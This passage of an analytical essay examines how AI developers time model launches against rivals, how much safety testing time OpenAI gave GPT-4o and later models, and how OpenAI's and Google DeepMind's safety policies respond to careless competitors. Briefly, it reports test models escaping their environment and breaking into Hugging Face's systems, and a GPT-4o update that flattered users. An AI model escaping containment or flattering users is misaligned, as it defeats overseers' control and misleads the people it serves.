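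The missing question wording also matters here. If OpenAI asked whether a rival would match GPT-4 by a fixed date, such as the end of March 2024, a delay would look very effective under the first account, because it would move the match from February to August. If OpenAI asked how many months a rival would need after the launch, the answer would be eleven with or without the delay. The forecasters' "reduction" could therefore mean a calmer race or the same race at a later date. A later race is still valuable if safety researchers use the extra time, but it doesn't make rivals more careful.

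Forecasters asked what will happen "if OpenAI delays" might assume that OpenAI would delay only if its testers had found something alarming or if it knew its rivals were far behind. Their forecast for a delay would then be lower because of the presumed reason, not because delaying slows anyone down. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by telling forecasters to assume it had picked the date by a coin toss. It may have done so, but it didn't publish enough to tell.

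### What a checkable forecast would have contained

OpenAI published a much better forecast about GPT-4 itself. Before training ended, it predicted the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and recorded the predictions. It extrapolated them from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI published the formula, showed the results for one group of problems and admitted that GPT-4 had done worse than predicted on the easiest group. It said it hoped that registering such predictions in advance would become "a common goal in the field".

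A forecast about rivals could have met much the same standard. OpenAI might have asked, "Will another company release a model that scores at least 86.4% on MMLU by 31 March 2024?" MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 86.4% was GPT-4's score. Each forecaster would give one probability assuming GPT-4 launched in March and another assuming it launched in September. Suppose the average was 60% for a March launch and 45% for a September launch.

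Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% in March 2024, so the answer was yes. Forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The 60% forecast gets (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Nobody can score the 45% forecast, because OpenAI didn't launch in September. But if the same forecasters did well on a few dozen questions about the actual launch, readers would have some reason to trust their forecasts about a September launch.

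A usable forecasting question has to specify the test method, define "release" and name a judge. In December 2023, for example, Google announced a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, using a method that samples many answers to each question. With the simpler method used for GPT-4's score, the model scored 83.7%, and the public couldn't use it until February 2024. If the deadline had been the end of December, forecasters could have argued over the result. OpenAI would also have needed questions about safety standards, such as how many weeks rivals would spend testing a finished model or whether they would publish a system card.

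Forecasters were already making public predictions about AI. The Metaculus question *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) set out criteria in advance and drew 49 forecasters. Their combined forecast was 16 November 2024, about six months later than the correct answer of 13 May 2024. *AI forecasting two years in* describes earlier forecasts of AI test scores, in which the true results fell in the far tail of the predicted ranges. Readers could see how badly those forecasters had done only because the ranges were public.

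OpenAI had some reason to keep its numbers private. A published estimate of when Google would catch up could help Google plan, or push it to hurry. But OpenAI could have given a sealed copy to an outside organisation and released it a year later, when it would have been little use to competitors.

OpenAI called its method "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates, but no published follow-up has come to light. No similar exercise has turned up in a later system card or safety policy from any developer either, though there are so many of these documents that one could easily have been missed. In the introduction to its GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models, but that finding does not cover how competitors would react. Anthropic did consider competitors when it held back Claude Mythos Preview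 in April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it wanted defenders to get ahead before less responsible developers had the same capabilities. That decision depended on how soon rivals would catch up anyway, whereas OpenAI had asked its forecasters whether its own launch would speed rivals up.

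## Launch dates moved to meet a rival: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2

OpenAI asked forecasters how rivals would react to GPT-4, but it didn't need them to learn the date of Google's annual developer conference, Google I/O. Google announced the 2024 date, 14 May, two months ahead, and its rivals could safely assume that it would show new AI products there. OpenAI presented its next major model, GPT-4o, on 13 May, the day before the conference.

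According to most accounts, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date before testers had a final model, and the safety tests had to fit into the time left. OpenAI therefore seems to have done more than bring a finished model forward by a few days.

### GPT-4o and one week of safety tests

GPT-4o could take in speech and images as well as text, and reply aloud with almost no pause. It was also OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework it had published in December 2023.

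In July 2024, The Washington Post reported, citing three anonymous sources, that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to speed through new tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had set a May launch date. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The staff did the tests in a single week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

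OpenAI conceded much of this, including that the tests took a week, but disagreed that a week was too short. A member of the preparedness team, which runs the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed", and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

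The team member also said that in April he and senior leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming. He said the team rehearsed for a few weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that it could start "the moment we have the model". The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to study them.

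This was a sensible plan for a company that didn't intend to move its launch date. A bad result would have changed which version OpenAI launched, but not when. (OpenAI has since been willing to drop a launch date, as when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.) The plan was weakest after the tests finished. Staff can run a prepared set of tests in a week, but a strange result may take longer to understand, and advisers who have a day or two with a scorecard can't easily question it.

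GPT-4o also had more than a single week of testing. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August, almost three months after the launch, whereas GPT-4's card had appeared with the model. It reports that more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June. That gave them about ten weeks before the launch and six after it. OpenAI squeezed the framework's own tests for catastrophic risks into the single week.

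The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's conference and draw attention away from it. None of the people in the Post's article had mentioned Google. The Journal put the testing time at nine days and reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that Altman moved the launch forward to 13 May after learning what Google planned for the 14th.

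OpenAI very likely chose GPT-4o's launch date because of Google, since a launch the day before a rival's biggest event is unlikely to be a coincidence. How much testing time it gave up is much less certain, because a legal complaint presents only one side's case and no internal schedule showing a later date has become public. Testers could have lost a week or several months, depending on when OpenAI would otherwise have launched.

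The Journal's sources said an analysis done after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to do something harmful. In the system card, OpenAI rated persuasion "medium", the highest score at which its framework allowed a release. The AI Report quotes the result behind that rating, which was that GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but were more persuasive in three of twelve cases.

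More than one sequence of events would fit both the Journal's account and the card. The hurried tests may have rated persuasion "low", and the later analysis may have raised it to "medium". In that case, more time would have made the card more accurate without changing the launch. But if the later analysis rated the model above "medium" and OpenAI then lowered the score, people were using a model that should not have been released under the framework. OpenAI hasn't said which happened.

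Persuasion has proved a hard risk to write a launch rule for. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk (Fortune, 2025). A safety researcher outside the company told Fortune that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a release and that OpenAI could reasonably address it through its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive.

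GPT-4o's best-known safety failure came almost a year after its launch. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily, and withdrew it three days later. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI admitted releasing the update despite its expert testers' concerns. More testing time might not have helped, because the testers had already warned OpenAI. No evidence connects the update to a rival, so it shouldn't count against the decision to launch GPT-4o before Google I/O.

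OpenAI was more careful with the voice feature, which attracted the most attention at the launch. Its demonstration came one day before Google showed Project Astra, a prototype assistant that could also talk about what it saw through a camera, on 14 May. But OpenAI held back the feature itself, delayed it again in June to improve how the model detects and refuses certain content, and didn't open it broadly to paying users until September. A company that mainly wants publicity that week can get it from a demonstration while it continues testing.

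### The promise to "pull up some releases" after DeepSeek R1

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price. A week later, Altman wrote on X that R1 was "an impressive model" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Chief executives rarely say so openly that a rival's launch will change their own release dates.

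Altman didn't say which releases he meant, and it is hard to find one that fits. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but this was on schedule. Altman had said on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that it would launch in a couple of weeks. Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web sources, followed on 2 February and GPT-4.5 on 27 February. OpenAI might have brought either forward, but it hadn't published an earlier plan to compare those dates with. In February Altman cancelled the separate release of o3, a larger reasoning model, then restored it in April.

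The promise may have been sincere, but OpenAI risked little by making it because nobody could have shown that the company broke it. On the day of the promise, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors worried about DeepSeek, so Altman also had good reason to reassure people that OpenAI would respond.

Four days later, he made a more useful, testable prediction. Answering questions on Reddit, he wrote that OpenAI would produce better models but would "maintain less of a lead" than in previous years. This proved correct less than ten months later, when Google released a model that beat OpenAI's best on many widely watched tests.

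### Testing time falls from months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate a new model, where it had once allowed months (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper spoke to eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes one of them as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

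The accounts of eight people with direct experience are good evidence that testers had less time, even though the newspaper didn't name them. The same month, METR, an independent evaluator, wrote publicly that it had received access to o3 three weeks before the release.

The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the fall in testing time, because GPT-4's six months included work other than testing, and many later models were modest upgrades of ones OpenAI had already tested. The company told the Financial Times that it had also made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and a head of safety there said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

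Automated tests help most with dangers that somebody has already thought of. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months. A team with six days can repeat the checks that caught those problems, but it has little chance of finding a new kind of problem that takes two months to notice. That search takes time even with faster computers, because people have to try unexpected things and work out what the results mean.

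The Financial Times' sources blamed competition for the shorter tests. That is plausible, but no single launch by Google or DeepSeek can explain the change, which the report describes as gradual over two years. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could have settled much of the dispute by publishing the dates when testers received the final version of each model and when that model launched.

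### The December 2025 alarm and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day. Goldman reports that the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users by then, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Altman had already told staff in an internal memo to expect "rough vibes" from Google's revival. On 1 December he sent another memo declaring a "code red", the phrase Google had used about ChatGPT three years earlier.

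The "code red" was mainly about which projects staff should work on. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman asked for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to put off work on advertising and on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the memo, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini AI outpaces ChatGPT*, the intended improvements were better personalisation, greater speed and reliability, and a wider range of topics.

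None of these reports lists safety testing among the postponed work. The lists came from leaks and may be incomplete, but they suggest that OpenAI made room for the surge mostly by delaying revenue. The delay to advertising was short, as OpenAI announced in mid-January 2026 that it would begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

It is less clear whether the alarm also changed the launch date of GPT-5.2, because reports of the original schedule differ. In early December Mathrubhumi, relaying The Information and The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI expected to release a model code-named Garlic in early 2026, possibly as GPT-5.2. Okemwa's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* quotes Tom Warren of The Verge as writing that OpenAI had planned GPT-5.2 for later in December and that "pressure from competitors has moved the release forward" to the 9th. OpenAI launched it on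 the 11th, 29 days after GPT-5.1.

Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters on launch day that GPT-5.2 wasn't a direct response to Gemini 3 and that the company had been building it for many months. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) quotes her as saying the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Other executives said customers including Notion and Box had been trying the model for several weeks, which means OpenAI had a working version before 1 December.

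Simo and Warren could both be right. Simo's statement about the date concerns the code red, which Altman declared on 1 December, while Warren wrote about pressure from competitors, which OpenAI had felt since 18 November at the latest. In the memo declaring the code red, Altman already promised a new reasoning model for the following week. So OpenAI may have moved the launch after seeing Gemini 3 but before declaring the code red. In that case, the code red wasn't why OpenAI chose that week. The months of development are consistent with Warren's report, because every frontier model takes months to build and its developer still has to choose a release date.

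Warren's account is more specific than Simo's denial, and he published it before the launch. It relies on unnamed sources, but OpenAI had an obvious reason not to look as if Google were setting its timetable. OpenAI probably did bring GPT-5.2 forward, by between a few days and three weeks. The early-2026 date would make the change larger, but it was a looser estimate for a model that didn't yet have a name.

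Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 later so that it could improve the model, according to Bellan (2025) in *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. Their request was about quality, and it doesn't show that anyone dropped a safety test.

The system card shows no obvious cut either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with the model, describes the company's approach to safety as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. It lists tests of forbidden content, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, hidden instructions in material the model reads, false statements, health advice and deception. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major models in detail, reported no major safety concerns in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, though he headed one section "Rush Job". The card rules out a visibly smaller programme of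 testing, but OpenAI could still have rushed the tests, since the card doesn't show how long staff had to run them.

On the day GPT-5.2 came out, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 "has had less of an impact on our metrics than we feared", The Standard reports. He had a motive to sound relaxed that day. But GPT-5.2 can't explain why the impact was smaller than feared, since it had only just been released, and ten days of extra work on ChatGPT are unlikely to have made much difference.

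OpenAI kept the alarm going anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that it would last eight weeks, with a new image generator in mid-December and a second large update in late January. The company seems to treat such alarms as routine. Windows Central quotes Altman as saying that they have usually been "six- or eight-week things", and he has said that DeepSeek set off an earlier one. He reasons that a company should react immediately to every serious threat because it can't tell early on which ones will grow. That makes sense if an unnecessary alarm only delays advertising by a few weeks. It makes less sense if each alarm also gives testers a week or two less to work, because OpenAI then loses that testing time even when the threat turns out to be small.

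### Do launches follow rivals more closely than chance would predict?

A few striking cases can't show how often developers time their releases around their rivals', because journalists notice launches that coincide and have little reason to write about those that don't. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides a broader record. The paper is about how quickly AI models lose sales, and it uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company.

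Zhang and colleagues rebuilt OpenRouter's weekly figures for each model from archived copies of its public rankings. They took test scores and prices from Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, and dated each model by the earlier of its release date on Artificial Analysis and its first week of use on OpenRouter. They called a model "frontier" if it ranked in the top tenth by ability among models available in the week it arrived.

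By that definition, developers released 30 frontier models in the 116 weeks to May 2026. Anthropic earned the most revenue on the marketplace in 106 of those weeks and released eight of the 30 models. Its median frontier release came one week after a rival's.

That pattern could arise even if Anthropic were not responding to its competitors, because rivals release so many models that one of them will often have launched something recently. If rivals together release r models a year at random moments, the probability that none of them has released anything in the past t years is e^(−rt), which falls to one half when t = 0.693/r. With 18 rival releases a year, the median time since the latest one is therefore 0.693/18 of a year, or two weeks. In Zhang and colleagues' data, rivals released 22 frontier models in 116 weeks, or about ten a year, so the median time by chance would be about 3.7 weeks.

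Anthropic's median gap of one week is clearly shorter than 3.7 weeks, but it comes from only eight releases. For the median to be one week, at least four of the eight must have come within a week of a rival's release. If the timing were random, each release would have a 17% chance of doing so, and the chance of four or more doing so would be about 3%. But the data are mostly weekly, so a recorded gap of one week could actually be almost two. Allowing a full two weeks raises the chance for each release to 32% and the chance of four or more to 22%.

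The number of rival releases is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues use 62 frontier models from almost the same period to measure how fast such models lose revenue, but they count only 30 when they discuss Anthropic's timing and don't explain the difference. If rivals made the same proportion of the 62 as of the 30, the median wait expected by chance would drop to about 1.7 weeks, and Anthropic's one-week wait would be unremarkable.

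Launches can also bunch together without any company reacting to another. Nvidia delivers each new generation of chips to several developers at around the same time, so their training runs may finish in the same season. Developers learn of new training methods from the same papers. Most companies prefer not to launch in the last week of December, and several want something new to show at their conferences. If rivals made all their releases in one half of the year, their release rate would double in those months, and the median wait for a launch in that period would fall from 3.7 weeks to about 1.8.

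To separate reactions from shared causes, it would help to compare the time from a rival's latest release to Anthropic's with the time from Anthropic's release to a rival's next one. If Anthropic were reacting and its rivals weren't, only the first interval would be unusually short. Shared causes, such as chip deliveries and conferences, would shorten both. Zhang and colleagues report only the first interval. Even with both, the comparison wouldn't distinguish reactions from shared causes if every company were reacting to every other, since that would also shorten both.

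Zhang and colleagues have much better evidence on why a company might hurry. The median frontier model on OpenRouter loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its first month on sale, and newer models from rivals take about four fifths of what it loses. Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that a model whose abilities stay fixed loses about 5% of its share every week while others improve. A developer that held back a finished model for three more weeks of testing would therefore launch with about 15% less share than if it had released the model immediately. After six months, which is how long OpenAI held back GPT-4, the loss would be about 75%.

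Those figures describe customers who can switch models by changing a single line of code. ChatGPT's subscribers probably switch more slowly, so OpenAI would lose less by waiting than the formula suggests. But the estimates show why developers may accept a few extra days of testing and resist a few extra months, even when they don't expect a particular rival launch. Developers could get those extra months of testing with less delay by letting testers start on early versions while training continues, as OpenAI did with its outside testers for GPT-4o, but the final model may behave differently from the one they tested.

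Rival developers have continued to launch models close together in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro two days later. There is no known report that Google changed its date, and models were released so often that month that the two-day gap could be a coincidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex even closer together, within minutes of each other on 5 February. With about 13 frontier releases a year and some 250 working days, two would fall on the same day by chance in roughly one year out of four, so the shared date alone is weak evidence of a reaction. Stronger evidence comes from TechCrunch, which reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. California time and that Anthropic then moved its launch fifteen minutes earlier. That change was too small to have affected its testing.

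## Clauses about rivals in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety policies

OpenAI moved its launch dates within days or weeks of a rival's news. A safety policy, however, has to last for years, so a company writing one must decide in advance how to respond if a competitor pulls ahead or takes risks the company would not.

OpenAI has promised in writing to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. OpenAI has also written that it may weaken its own safeguards, within limits, if a careless rival builds or releases a dangerous model. Google DeepMind has neither clause, but it argues that some of its safeguards achieve little unless other developers adopt them too.

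### The promise to stop and assist

The promise to help a rival comes from the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles that, according to Willison (2026), dates from April 2018. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety, so it said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The two sides would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

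In other words, the trigger applies once the median estimate puts the rival's success less than two years away. Developers rarely attach a probability and a deadline to a promise about competitors. But OpenAI didn't say who would make the estimate or on what evidence, and it didn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". Even if a rival pointed to its safety framework, its published tests and the models it had delayed, OpenAI could reply that it disagreed with the rival's values.

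The rival must also be about to succeed "before we do". Suppose OpenAI gives a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 70% chance. The rival meets the example trigger, but OpenAI could say that it expects to get there first and keep competing. The clause never requires a company to stop while it believes it is ahead. OpenAI wrote in the same Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence.

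OpenAI's Charter doesn't specify who would decide whether to step aside for a rival, but it would probably be the board. When OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under the memorandum, directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If stepping aside for a rival is such an issue, the directors couldn't refuse on the grounds that investors would lose too much money. But the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), which is critical of the reorganisation, points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue.

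It is unclear how far OpenAI still stands by the promise. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited it as one way the company had tried to give itself good incentives. The 2025 memorandum requires the new corporation to publish the Charter and describes the Charter as setting out the principles the corporation will use. Six months later, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) listed five principles and left out the promise. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

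Altman did write that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is weaker than the Charter's promise to stop competing, because companies can collaborate on a safety problem while still competing. But he didn't say that the new principles replaced the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the promise is probably still official policy. There is little sign that OpenAI has prepared to carry it out, and doing so would be difficult because an agreement between two leading competitors to stop competing could break antitrust law.

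The trigger has arguably already applied. In March 2025, Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company, told the White House that it expected AI to match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, less than two years away. If OpenAI had believed this forecast and accepted that Anthropic shared its values, it could have justified continuing to compete only by relying on the words "before we do". It had a basis for doing so, since Altman had written that January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. No regulator, rival or OpenAI director seems to have argued publicly in 2025 or 2026 that OpenAI was obliged to step aside. Not For Private Gain asked only that the company confirm its commitment and describe how it had prepared.

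### When OpenAI may weaken its safeguards

The clause about careless rivals is in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model with "High" capability could make an existing danger much worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of danger, and needs safeguards during development too.

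OpenAI added the clause in April 2025. It applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
2. OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
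3. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back up that claim.

Under the first condition, OpenAI can't weaken its safeguards just because it expects a rival to behave badly. The fourth also sets a limit that is easy to state, though outsiders may struggle to check whether OpenAI stays within it.

The conditions still leave OpenAI a good deal of discretion. It doesn't define a meaningful increase in risk, set a deadline for the public acknowledgement, or say who will receive the information comparing the two sets of safeguards. It also doesn't promise to let anyone independent confirm the rival's conduct. OpenAI's in-house Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides, but the safety committee of the nonprofit's board can overrule the leadership. Under the California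 memorandum, the committee can stop a release even when the framework's thresholds would allow it. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay.

A rival's model can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' released models already create. None of the four conditions applies to that step. The group could in principle accept a set of safeguards partly because a similar model is already on sale, without anyone calling this an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing major models, so it might disclose such reasoning, but it may summarise or redact what it publishes.

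OpenAI measures how much a model would help someone trying to make a weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's later release can't change whether OpenAI's own model counts as dangerous. Meta, by contrast, reserved the highest risk level in its February 2025 framework for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that rule, a Meta model could drop out of the highest level if a rival released a model that could do the same thing. Microsoft, in a framework from the same month, also considered how much a model adds to what is already available, including models that anyone can download.

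OpenAI's clause is harder to apply to Critical models, because a promise to stay "more protective" than a rival means little if the company hasn't settled its own normal standard. In April 2025, OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what safeguards Critical models would need, so it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had. It also expected to update the framework before it reached the Critical level. But in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattacks under the existing framework. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards for Astra.

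The April 2025 framework appears to be still in force. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite as under way, but no replacement has come to light. In May 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking its commitments in that document. The April 2025 framework remains the company's own statement of how it manages the most serious risks, so OpenAI may face no penalty if it weakens safeguards without the acknowledgement it promised.

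### Google DeepMind's appeal to the rest of the industry

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and updated it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version. The framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds much like OpenAI's, and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one.

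Google DeepMind's argument about rivals was at first mainly about security. In its post announcing the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) called security "a collective-action problem" because one company's precautions are worth much less to society if others don't take them. For example, if Google protects a model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy) but a rival leaves an equally capable model unprotected, a foreign intelligence service can steal the rival's model instead.

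Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework applied this reasoning more widely. The company presented some of the measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This escape clause was broader than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind didn't promise to confirm what a rival had done, announce a change or stay more careful than the least careful company.

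In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed that warning. In version 3.0, its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the same measures as "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole" and states that they would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". Version 3.1, released on 17 April 2026, changes only the spelling of "organisations" in those sentences.

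In the earlier wording, Google DeepMind made a claim about how well safeguards work and also warned about what it might do itself. The later wording keeps only the claim. The company can still loosen its rules, since it reserves the right to change its approach as it learns more, but it no longer singles out its rivals' behaviour as a reason to do so.

The word "only" makes the claim too strong. If Google's model is more capable than a rival's unprotected one, protecting it still keeps thieves from getting the extra capabilities. Some dangers also don't depend on what rivals do. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stronger isolation at OpenAI could have prevented that attack, whatever precautions other developers took.

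### A rival releases a dangerous model

Suppose developer X releases a model that can help people with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The model's only safeguard is a simple filter, which users soon learn to get around. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have an equally capable model ready, with much stronger safeguards.

| Policy | What the company may do | What it must do first | What it must publish about the change |
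| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Charter | Go on competing with X | Nothing | Nothing |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Weaken its biological safeguards, but not to X's level | Confirm what X has done and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise | An acknowledgement of the change, with information shared to show its safeguards are still stronger than X's |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Revise its approach, as it can at any time | Nothing specific to X | Nothing specific to X |

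OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to start assisting it. The promise doesn't cover a careless rival, even one a year from building AGI, so OpenAI remains free to race it. This makes sense if the aim is for a careful company to build AGI first. It also means the promise doesn't apply in the situation that worries people most, when the leading company is reckless.

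Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would first have to test X's model. If X lets anyone download the model, OpenAI can remove the filter and measure what the model can do. If X only sells access, OpenAI can see how often the model refuses dangerous requests, but not whether X watches for suspicious users, bans them or guards the weights against theft. OpenAI counts all of these as safeguards, so in that case it would find it difficult to confirm rigorously that X lacks comparable ones without X's cooperation, although X would have little reason to hide good safeguards.

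OpenAI would next have to estimate how much harm its own change would add. If it went ahead, it could, for example, answer some of the biologists' questions that its filters now block, but it couldn't remove its safeguards or copy X's. The framework wouldn't require any change, so OpenAI could also leave its safeguards alone and urge governments to act against X.

Google DeepMind could keep its safeguards while noting that they now do less good. It could also use its remarks about the rest of the industry to justify weakening them, but it has set no test for when that justification is good enough.

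### Is restraint wasted when a rival shows none?

A hypothetical example shows why these clauses are appealing. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts. If no other model is capable enough, 5 people get help. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with no effective safeguards, and 80 of the 100 switch to it, all 80 get help, as does 1 of the 20 who still use OpenAI's model, for a total of 81.

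If OpenAI now weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 60% of attempts, 8 of its 20 get help and the total rises to 88. Before X's release, the same change would have raised the total from 5 to 40. OpenAI's strictness prevented 35 cases then and prevents only 7 now, but its filters still turn away scientists with honest questions. Some of those customers will move to X, and if many do, the least careful company gains money and influence.

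OpenAI has told the public in advance when it might weaken its safeguards and what it would disclose, which has some merit. A company that promises never to weaken its safeguards, and then does so under pressure, damages trust in all its promises.

A credible clause could even discourage X from rushing. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if OpenAI responds to X's rush after m months, X gets 5 for those m months and 2 for the remaining 12 − m, an average of 2 + m/4 over the year. That is less than the 4 it would get by waiting, as long as OpenAI responds in under eight months. But the conditions that make OpenAI's clause safer also make it a poor deterrent. OpenAI must investigate first, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and remain more careful than X, so X would keep much of its advantage.

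The case for loosening also has a flaw, which is visible in the same numbers. Seven more people getting help with a biological weapon is a 9% increase, and one success could kill thousands. OpenAI might or might not call that increase meaningful. If three other developers each made a similar change, each could describe its own contribution as small.

The comparison also depends on X's model staying available. Suppose a government forces X to withdraw it three months later and all 100 people return to OpenAI. Then 40 of them would get help under the weakened safeguards, compared with 5 under the original ones. If X kept its model on sale and improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to keep its own stronger, but OpenAI didn't say in the framework that it would restore its old standard if the reason for the change disappeared. The argument for loosening safeguards is therefore strongest when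 the rival's model can't be recalled, as when thousands of people have already downloaded it.

Fortune reported critics' objections to OpenAI's clause the day after it appeared. The obvious worry is that each company will cite another's weaker safeguards as a reason to weaken its own. OpenAI's fourth condition prevents the worst version of this, because OpenAI and Google couldn't take turns undercutting each other if both promised to stay more protective than the other. But both could still cite a third developer and lower their safeguards to just above its level. If a newcomer then released a model with even weaker safeguards, both could lower theirs again, leaving everyone only slightly more protective than the least careful developer.

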